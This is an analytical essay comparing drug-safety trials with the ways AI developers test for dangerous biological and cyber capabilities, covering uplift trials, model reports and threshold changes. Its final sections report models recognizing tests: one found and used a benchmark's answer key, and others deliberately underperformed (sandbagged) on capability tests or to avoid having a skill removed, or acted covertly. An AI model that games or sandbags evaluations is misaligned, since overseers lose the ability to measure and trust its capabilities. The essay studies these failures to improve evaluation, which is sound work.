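The participants had five tasks, all with harmless materials. Three tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed the core sequence, and the main outcome was completing all three. Staff gave safety training but no technical instruction, and participants had to work out which materials they needed.

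| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 (about 0.97 to 1.6) |
| Core sequence, estimated from all five tasks | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five tasks | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

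Slightly fewer people completed the core sequence with AI than without it, but only nine people completed it in total. The confidence interval for AI's effect runs from a reduction of about three-quarters to an increase of more than two and a half times.

The trial was better protected against bias than most tests by AI developers. The researchers registered its design publicly before participants began. Neither the staff who assessed the samples nor the statisticians knew which group a sample came from. Two coordinators who collected the samples did know, but they had no part in assessment or analysis. The participants inevitably knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort.

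The researchers replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They also lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received too little material to produce more. They made both changes before learning which group was which, so they could not have chosen them to favour a particular result.

The money came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up, and from two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. However, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which also authorized publication. The board considered whether publishing could help someone misuse biology, which is a legitimate reason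 for such a review, but its makeup gave an industry body a say in whether the results would appear. Staff from six AI companies also helped with the study's design and operations.

### Planned and achieved power

The researchers based the size of the trial on pilot work, which suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had 90% power to detect that difference. In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates of 12% and 27%. Both sets of predictions were far too high, mainly because assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than expected.

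Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, given that only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. If AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, which is an odds ratio of 2, the trial would have missed the effect roughly two times in three. Power was 73% for an odds ratio of 3, close to the effect the researchers had planned for. By a rough calculation, 80% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 would have required about 300 people per group, four times as many as took part.

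The small rosiglitazone trials had the same difficulty, because few of their participants had heart attacks. The event counted here was success in the laboratory, which the researchers could have made more common by setting easier tasks or allowing more time. But easier tasks would have been less like the work a dangerous project requires.

### Partial success

To get more information from the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They assumed that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so the results for each task help to estimate the effects on the others. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an 86% probability that AI helped at all. The interval in the table is a credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions are right. Its upper limit,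 2.62, happens to be the same as that of the confidence interval for the core sequence.

This estimate is more informative than the nine completions but less reliable. The researchers devised the analysis after seeing the results, and its assumption that the effects are related is questionable because AI seems to have helped much more with some tasks than with others. The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, and those in the AI group who completed that task did so about six days sooner on average. For assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group ordered materials sooner than the internet group but was about equally likely to order the right ones.

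The result for growing cells also depends on which participants the analysis includes. Among all participants, the difference just missed significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks separately, because each measured a different skill. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the significance threshold from 5% to 1.25%, and even the result among regular attenders would not have been significant. Without the correction, their analysis left a possible effect visible, unlike OpenAI's.

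The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group did better on 21 of the 22. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. A separate analysis for each task estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people get further. Partial progress matters for judging danger because someone with more than eight weeks might finish what the participants had only begun.

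People more skilled at using AI might also have got more help from the models. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, even though the health of cells is judged partly by how they look. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone may not have helped.

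### How the trials summarized their results

Hong and colleagues concluded that the models gave novices a modest benefit but "did not substantially increase" how many of them completed complex laboratory work. The second claim is too strong, because the confidence interval extends to an increase of 2.62 times. That would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%, which most people would call substantial. A more accurate summary would be that too few people finished to tell. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate of the risk.

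Under the FDA's 2008 guidance, an upper limit of 2.62 for a diabetes drug's heart risk would have been too high, since the margin for approval was 1.8. No comparable margin exists for AI. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was not yet clear how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and Hong and colleagues wrote that there was still no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift.

OpenAI summarized its study as showing that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of biological threat creation. "At most" suggests an upper limit, but 0.88 points was the average gain among experts, and the true gain could be higher. If OpenAI's footnote applies to the experts and their result was only just significant, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 1.9 points, so the true gain could be twice the one OpenAI reported. OpenAI added that the result was not conclusive,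 but Bloomberg's report, which Marcus quotes, repeated the words "at most".

Walsh objected to the summary for a different reason, which was that the study measured whether people could find information, not whether they could create a threat. He also noted that company funding leaves a perceived conflict of interest, although outside researchers may not have access to unreleased models like the research version of GPT-4.

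*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such trials, would correct some of these problems but could make another worse. It recommends reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals instead of relying on a yes-or-no test, and warns against underpowered trials. But it also sets a significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims that AI has an effect. That threshold is reasonable when a company claims its model makes doctors more accurate, but in the Active Site trial it would have cut the power to detect an odds ratio of 2 from 36% to about 10% or less.

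### Later trials and newer models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks, using models from about the same time as those in Active Site's trial. The trial gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that had expert results.

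The design was less rigorous than Active Site's. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned, and the trial was not double-blind. These weaknesses probably don't explain a fourfold difference. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, which suggests that a more skilled user would have gained more.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The figures support this, since the lower limit for the computer tasks (2.63) is just above the upper limit for a typical laboratory task (2.62). But the two trials measured different things, since someone can answer a question correctly on the first day, while a laboratory task takes weeks and can fail at any step.

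Amazon tested an unnamed newer model before release. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 people with little technical training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. In the biology part, 90 people first worked with only the internet and 49 had the model from the start. On a second day, 45 of the 90 used the model to revise their plans. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

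Amazon would declare "material uplift" only if the model's help improved the same measure both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. Each improvement had to be significant after a Bonferroni correction and equal to at least 10% of the measure's range. The researchers found no material uplift in biology.

Setting a minimum effect in advance is sensible, but this rule makes uplift hard to find. If the model's true effect on a measure were exactly 10% of the range in both comparisons, the observed effect would fall below 10% by chance about half the time in each. The measure would pass both less than half the time, even before the test for significance. The confidence interval for a measure that fails the rule may still extend above the minimum, so failing does not rule out material uplift.

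Despite the rule, Amazon found that its model gave material uplift with radiological plans. The company reported this, added safeguards and tested the model again. Gupta and colleagues write that the revised model no longer exceeded the threshold. They also list a much smaller Anthropic trial from 2025, with eight to ten people per condition, which found that plans improved 2.53-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold with Claude Sonnet 4. Companies' own trials can therefore find uplift, even when the trials are small, if the effect is large enough.

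Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from less evidence. The company gave 20 people without a science background five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used the company's model, Beam, and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 points and Kimi users 6.6, but one Kimi user, who scored 56, accounted for most of the difference.

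Reflection AI acknowledged that the sample was small and the difference was not significant, yet concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial could not show this, because it had no group without AI. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 is a reasonable way to test whether Beam adds to the danger from models already available. But if both models helped people equally, the comparison would show no difference, just as comparing two drugs that both cause heart attacks could make each look safe. Ten people are also too few to show that help is rare. One of the ten Beam users scored above zero, and the 95% confidence interval for the true share extends to about 45%.

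The trials by Amazon and Reflection AI tested written plans, so they provide no direct evidence about what people can do with newer models in a laboratory. Reflection AI reports that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

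## What AI developers' reports say when they rule out a dangerous capability

Trials with human participants are too slow to repeat for every new model, so to rule out a dangerous capability, developers rely mainly on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks that the model attempts by itself) and on the judgement of experts who have used the model. Outsiders learn about this evidence from the model report, which may contain very little of it. Meta publicly reported its chemical and biological tests on Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, in a single sentence, stating that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that readers cannot tell whether Meta tested the model with or without its safeguards.

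### The STREAM checklist and three reports from 2025

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, lists what a model report should contain about each chemistry or biology benchmark. Its 28 criteria cover the threat the test addresses, how the test was written and graded, how the developer elicited the model's capabilities, the model's score, a comparison with human experts, and the reasoning behind the developer's conclusion. An incomplete answer can earn half a point. For example, a report gets half a point for a labelled confidence interval and the full point if it also gives the number of times the model took the test. Developers may leave out dangerous details if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, has seen them and vouches for them in the report.

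McCaslin and colleagues use an invented example to show why reports need to describe elicitation fully. A model scores 47% under standard conditions and 64% with extra software, a larger computing budget and the best of five answers. If the developer had decided that a score below 60% rules out the capability, only the standard test would rule it out.

Like CONSORT, STREAM deals only with reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for an accurate description of a worthless test.

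In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM checklist, which all three had helped to write, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those reports appeared between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the results show what the developers disclosed of their own accord.

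Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, which leaves 23. Of these, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including 8 that were fully met by at least one. No report met the other seven. Descriptions of individual tests were much less complete than these totals suggest. The best-described test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4, and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

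None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have falsified the developer's conclusion. The last two omissions matter most for a negative finding, because readers cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's abilities or weak testing, or whether any score would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not explain how the results would combine to show a higher or lower risk.

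Developers may have good reasons for some of this. Details of elicitation could help attackers or competitors, and developers may prefer to weigh all the evidence together rather than commit to a formula. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers share sensitive details with an outside body and publish an indicative set of results that would worry them, which they could revise later.

Scoring the reports required judgement, and only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report. The researchers discussed all the scores and invited each company's safety team to object before finalizing them. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so they probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was.

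In its Gemini 2.5 Pro report, Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, a reader who saw the experts' scores would have asked why Google DeepMind thought the model lacked dangerous capabilities.

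### Two models with the same score

The virology test also caused a problem in the o3 report, because OpenAI used an easier format than the one recommended by SecureBio, the biosecurity organization that designed the test. The test is meant to measure whether a model can fix problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had the model pick one correct answer from a list, while SecureBio recommends requiring the model to identify every correct answer. SecureBio later tested both o3 and an earlier OpenAI model, o1, in the harder format.

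| Format of the virology test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer (OpenAI's report) | 59% | 59% |
| Identify all correct answers (SecureBio) | 35% | 44% |

On OpenAI's figures, o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of troubleshooting. On SecureBio's, it was clearly better.

One possible explanation is that the easier format had a ceiling, a point beyond which extra ability no longer raises the score. A ceiling can be far below 100% if some questions are flawed. Suppose 40 of 100 questions have a wrong answer in the key or lack information needed to solve them, and both models can pick a correct answer to the other 60. Apart from lucky guesses, both models will score 60%, even if one knows much more than the other. If they have to identify all the correct answers, those 60 questions become harder, and the stronger model might get 44 right and the weaker one 35.

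The ceiling may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, and chance may have played a part. On a 300-question test, two scores of 59% are compatible with a true difference of up to about 8 points, or somewhat less if the models tend to fail the same questions. The o3 report gave no labelled confidence intervals for this test, so readers could not see how weak the tied scores were as evidence of equal ability.

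SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report, so OpenAI is hardly to blame for not following it. But it could have warned readers that the format might hide a difference, as it did when it changed the format of another test, ProtocolQA. A ceiling is especially misleading when a developer argues that a new model is safe because it is barely better than an older one.

### Strong scores and claims of safety

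In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued that the companies' reports mostly did not support their claims of safety. His main complaint was that models often did well on the tests for dangerous capabilities, and the companies did not explain how those results showed that the models were safe enough.

OpenAI reported four biology tests of o3. The model matched or beat human experts on three, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturation, meaning that o3 had almost reached the top score. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. It did not explain which result would have shown that they could already do so. In cybersecurity, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks. Anthropic ruled out dangerous capabilities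 in Opus 4, even though Sonnet 3.7 had already succeeded on two of the three networks.

OpenAI's September 2024 report on o1-preview shows how hard it can be to find a test that is easier than the dangerous task but that the model still clearly fails. OpenAI judged that the model could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. But the final version scored 81% on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA test, where experts with internet access had scored about 79%. On a test about assembling DNA, the model scored 39%, well below the experts' 60%. However, the experts could use specialized software that was unavailable to the model, and those questions may well be harder than some of the work a dangerous project requires.

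Stein-Perlman also argued that weak elicitation made the models look less capable than they were. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from an earlier version of Claude Sonnet, while METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had got 0.51 from the same version. Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable but did not explain the gap. Google DeepMind first gave a score of about 0.15 on the only AI research test it reported. The score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

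Some readers defended the companies' high thresholds. They argued that a model could beat experts on a benchmark and still be of little use in practice, because benchmarks rarely require a model to keep track of a long project or learn from experience. The Active Site trial, in which AI models often gave novices wrong DNA sequences, gives this argument some support. But if high scores on these tests do not indicate danger, developers need other evidence to show when a model has become dangerous. Stein-Perlman himself doubted that better tests would much change the companies' decisions about training and release.

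### Testing with safeguards on and off

Testing a model with its safeguards on shows what an ordinary user can get from it and how well the safeguards work, while testing it with them off shows what someone could get after breaking the safeguards, stealing the model or retraining it. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report both results, because each combination has different consequences.

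| Safeguards off | Safeguards on | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Model refuses dangerous requests | Probably safe to release, even if someone removes the safeguards |
| No dangerous capability found | Model often complies | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| Dangerous capability found | Model refuses dangerous requests | May be safe to offer under restrictions, if nobody can get round the safeguards or steal the model |
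| Dangerous capability found | Model often complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

If a developer tests only with safeguards on and the model refuses everything, the result fits both the first and third rows. Neither kind of test can establish the worst case, because someone may find a new way around the safeguards, and better elicitation may reveal an ability the developer missed.

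By early 2025, few companies reported both. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not disclose how often it still refused. For Gemini 1.5, Google reported only tests with safeguards on, although customers could easily remove the safeguards by retraining the model on data of their choice. Outside testers, including METR and Britain's AI safety institute, also worked mainly with safeguards on, possibly because they had no access to other versions.

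A low score from a model tested without its safeguards also needs checking. Meta tested versions of its models "without guardrails" that still refused some requests. McCaslin and colleagues note that o1 scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the retraining that stops a model from refusing can also make it less capable.

Anthropic now offers the same model under two names. Its November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), says that Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while approved organizations can apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable blocks a biology request, an older model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead. A biology test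 of Fable would therefore partly measure Opus 5. Anthropic also recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early use, but that figure doesn't measure how much biology the model knows.

### Models treated as dangerous without proof

Since mid-2025, developers have become less likely to claim that their best models lack dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require stricter safeguards. Anthropic released the model with those safeguards, although it had not shown that the model was dangerous. Within months, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities.

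This shifts the burden of proof to the developer, much as the FDA shifted it to the makers of diabetes drugs in 2008. A developer that cannot show that a model is harmless has to treat it as harmful. But the public's protection then depends on the safeguards, so the developer has to give convincing evidence that they work.

Developers still rule out more serious capabilities. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic had classified Opus 5 the same way, and it also treats the smaller Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

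In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework, and on September 1 it placed the model at that level. Anthropic wrote that it saw "no indication" that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, which is a weaker statement than ruling them out. The companies define their levels differently, so these classifications do not show which model is more dangerous.

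### The evidence against CB-2

Anthropic based its case that Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 capabilities largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and did not improve on several weaknesses that, in Anthropic's view, had kept Mythos 5.1 from qualifying as CB-2. This argument is reasonable if the tests could have revealed an improvement and the finding about Mythos 5.1 was sound.

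Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 expressed "some uncertainty" about that finding. The finding depended mostly on a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. One automated test, on designing RNA sequences, gave human participants two to three hours and the model one million tokens (the units of text developers use to measure and price a model's work). At Anthropic's prices, that many tokens cost about $50, enough to pay a specialist for roughly 12 to 20 minutes. The model had not reached the top score, so a larger budget might have improved its result. Outside reviewers who raised these objections still agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably had not crossed the threshold. They were more worried that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities.

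Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside organizations that tested the model before release. In the summary of its report, however, Anthropic cites outside testing to support its conclusion about AI research but not its conclusion about CB-2.

Anthropic reached the same negative finding for Mythos 5.2 in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the main evidence. Participants used the model on a task involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and experts graded their reports. No report written with this or any earlier model had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that had little to do with the problem. These failings matter because someone trying to invent a weapon would need to know which ideas were worth pursuing.

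Other results suggest the opposite. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one task, and 14 of the 16 in the other, thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days. Their estimate for work done with Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. These are opinions, and participants can easily misjudge how they would have done without the model, but if the graders were right, it saved experts weeks of work. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which may have lowered their scores. A real weapons project would have much longer than 16 hours to fix such problems.

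Whether this evidence rules out CB-2 depends on how the threshold is worded. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a page on a site that tracks company policies, describes a change Anthropic had made to the wording by May 2026. The earlier wording focused on assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model reaches the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Saving experts weeks of work could count as assistance under the earlier wording, but it wouldn't meet the new threshold because the experts are still needed.

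Anthropic called the change a clarification, and the old wording may well have been too vague to apply, but the timing raises suspicion. In June 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. That judgment would have been harder to defend under the earlier wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an "updated threshold" for novel weapons among its policy changes, which may be the same revision.

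Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but complains that Anthropic does not say what higher result would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues found the same omission in the reports of spring 2025. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 put less emphasis on thresholds that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall judgement of risk, according to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the company's report about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. One reason may be that this model had already reached the top scores on many of the tests.

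An overall judgement can include evidence that a single score leaves out, but it makes gradual change easy to overlook. If each new model is only modestly better than the last, a developer can rule out the same dangerous capability many times while the total improvement becomes large. In a review of an earlier report, *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had made the right decision about release but that its process was "breaking down".

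### A threshold with a number

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is easier to check because part of it is a number. The company asks whether its models have doubled the pace of its own AI development. It concluded that they had not in the case of Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz reports an estimated acceleration of 1.88 times, with a confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeated calculations gave a figure of 2 or more.

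The best estimate is below the threshold, but the interval extends above it. Under the rule the FDA applied to diabetes drugs, this result would not have been enough, because the upper limit would have had to be below 2. METR had separately estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3, but for a newer model that Anthropic was using internally.

The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic disclosed in an investor filing that it had determined it met the threshold. The policy applies when the company observes or expects such an acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models.

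## Where the comparison between drug harms and AI capabilities holds and fails

A test of a diabetes drug or an AI model has not ruled out a danger if the confidence interval extends past the safety threshold. Other lessons from drug trials apply less well to AI. The table pairs the main ways drug trials miss or lose harms with their nearest counterparts in AI testing.

| In drug trials | Nearest counterpart in AI testing | Match |
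|---|---|---|
| Ascertainment: staff wait for complaints instead of asking | Elicitation: testers use a careless prompt, few tools or no extra training | Good |
| Coding: a mild or broad term covers a severe event | Scoring rules: the format gives a weaker and a stronger model the same score | Good |
| Comparison drug: both drugs may cause the same harm | Comparison model: both models may give the same dangerous help | Good |
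| Publication: the article omits events that staff recorded | Model report: the developer omits tests or describes them too briefly to judge | Good |
| Underpowered trial: too few patients for a rare event | Few participants in an uplift trial, or few attempts by a model | Good for uplift trials, weak for attempts |
| Run-in period: people who tolerate the drug badly leave before randomization | Restricted version: the model refuses questions it could answer | Weak |
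| No counterpart | The model recognizes the test and behaves differently | None |

Elicitation resembles ascertainment because both determine whether an existing danger shows up in the results. But elicitation has an advantage, because a working attack on a computer system counts as a success no matter which prompt produced it, whereas asking patients detailed questions also turns up unrelated aches and colds, which can obscure a harm.

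A trial with a run-in correctly measures a drug's effects, but only on people who tolerate it. Likewise, a test of a restricted model correctly measures only what an ordinary user can get from it. But a doctor can stop prescribing a drug to someone who reacts badly, while a developer cannot exclude the people who get around its safeguards, who are the people the test is about.

Giving a model few attempts at a task is only weakly comparable to enrolling few patients in a drug trial. More patients only make the estimate of a risk more precise, while more attempts make the model more likely to succeed at least once. Attempts are also much easier to add. A sponsor may need years to recruit ten times as many patients, whereas a developer can often repeat an automated test ten times within days.

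### One success and an average risk

A drug harm is measured as a rate, so one heart attack among 4,000 people on a drug doesn't show that the drug causes heart attacks unless there is a comparison group. A capability is closer to the most a model can do. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer system even once without help, testers can conclude that it has the ability without a comparison group.

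An AI test that finds a dangerous capability is much stronger evidence than a drug trial that finds a harm, but a test that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a trial that finds nothing. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, a developer that tries ten times has a 90% chance of seeing no success, while someone who tries 1,000 times will almost certainly see at least one.

A model's best performance matters most when an attacker can check each attempt quickly. An attack on a copy of a program either works or fails, so the attacker can run 1,000 attempts and keep the one that works. Someone who follows a model's laboratory instructions may need weeks to discover that they were wrong. For that person, the model's usual performance matters more than its best, so the capability is more like a rate, such as how often a drug causes harm.

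Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one, because a model that fails a task may succeed with better tools or further training. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw in a benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts. Drug trials have no equivalent, because better questions can reveal more of a drug's harms but don't make the drug more harmful.

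Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception in principle for misuse by people, because testers then need to find only what attackers could find. Testers can also have advantages attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safeguards and permission to retrain it. Those advantages largely disappear if someone steals the model or the developer releases it for anyone to download. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the tests then in use missed important routes to misuse or failed to bring out the models' full abilities.

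### Looking for the danger on purpose

Drug trials usually record harms as a by-product of measuring a benefit, whereas dangerous capability tests are designed to look for the danger. A capability test that finds nothing is therefore stronger evidence than a drug trial that finds no harm. The developer can choose tasks close to the one it fears and repeat them without hurting anyone, while a drug's sponsor has to wait until enough patients fall ill.

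However, a drug trial that records whatever patients report can turn up a harm nobody expected, while an AI developer can look only for dangers that someone has thought of. A set of virology questions, for example, cannot reveal that a model is good at fraud. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that every method of testing for misuse rests on assumptions about the attacker, and that automated tests poorly represent the repeated exchanges of real misuse.

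Drug researchers also have a clearer idea of what to look for. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, give the example of liver damage, for which medicine has established measurements and good estimates of what happens to patients afterwards. AI developers have no comparable indicators of catastrophic harm. Researchers in a drug trial can count actual injuries, whereas a high score on a biology test is at most a step towards harm.

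AI developers sometimes want to find the skill they test for, whereas a drug company never wants to find that its drug causes heart attacks. A model that finds flaws in software is valuable to companies that want to fix them, and skill in biology is valuable to research laboratories. Staff who build tools to improve a model's programming can also use them to test its ability to carry out cyberattacks. A low score is therefore more convincing for a skill the developer is trying hard to sell than for one with no legitimate market. But the prospect of profit can also tempt a developer to play down a high score to avoid strict safeguards, which make the product less useful to paying customers.

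Developers can put considerable effort into getting a score they want, as Meta did in April 2025. Ferrara (2026) recounts in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* that the company submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a public ranking of chat models. That version briefly came second, but Meta had released a different one to the public. When a developer reports that its model lacks a dangerous capability, readers have reason to ask whether it made a similar effort to get a high score on that test.

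### Models that recognize a test

A drug acts the same way in a trial as outside it, even if patients and doctors guess who is taking it, but an AI model may act differently when it is being tested. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and had then found the answer key and used it.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that this is not an isolated case. When Anthropic examined its models' internal activity, it found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive coding. In real conversations with users who had agreed to the research, the figure was under 1%. A model can register that it is being tested without acting on it, so these percentages don't show how often recognition changed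 a result.

A model that recognizes a test may score higher or lower as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how well models recognize tests, distinguishes cheating, as on BrowseComp, from sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Only sandbagging would make a dangerous model look harmless. Ferrara cites experiments in which researchers got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous capabilities while keeping their general ability. In others, by the nonprofit Apollo Research, models did badly on a mathematics test to avoid having their mathematical skill removed.

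Vishwarupe and colleagues work out which conclusions remain valid when a model behaves differently during testing. If a model does something in a test, a developer can still conclude that it is able to do it, at least under the test's conditions. But if the developer concludes that a behaviour stays below some limit, the behaviour may actually exceed it. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a limit of 10%. But being tested reduces its scheming by 20 percentage points, so it schemes 25% of the time in ordinary use.

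Most negative findings have this weakness because they depend on a score staying below a limit. More test runs narrow the confidence interval around the 5% but provide no information about the 25%. The developer would instead have to compare how the model behaves in conditions that resemble a test and in conditions that resemble ordinary use.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognizes a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changes little when they state that they are being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research found a larger effect. When they suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, it acted covertly more often. Their experiment examined the model's conduct, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a model would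 deliberately underperform on a biology test. One outside evaluator declined to assess whether a model was aligned (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

Testers may overcome some sandbagging by retraining a model on correct answers to similar questions, so that it starts to use knowledge it had been withholding. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work for known skills, such as exploiting familiar software flaws. It cannot work for a skill that no human has, because nobody can write the correct answers.

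### Secrecy and the regulator's access

Publishing the prompts that best extract dangerous biological information from a model might endanger people, unlike publishing a full list of a drug's side effects. AI developers therefore have a legitimate reason for secrecy that drug companies lack, though they can also use it as an excuse. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that legitimate reasons fall far short of explaining all the gaps in public reporting. They describe a partial remedy in which METR read the unredacted version of a safety document and could therefore comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

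Drug regulators see more than what companies choose to publish. As Carpenter and Ezell explain, a company must register a drug with the FDA before testing it on people in the United States. The FDA then follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company and receives a massive dossier before deciding whether to approve the drug.

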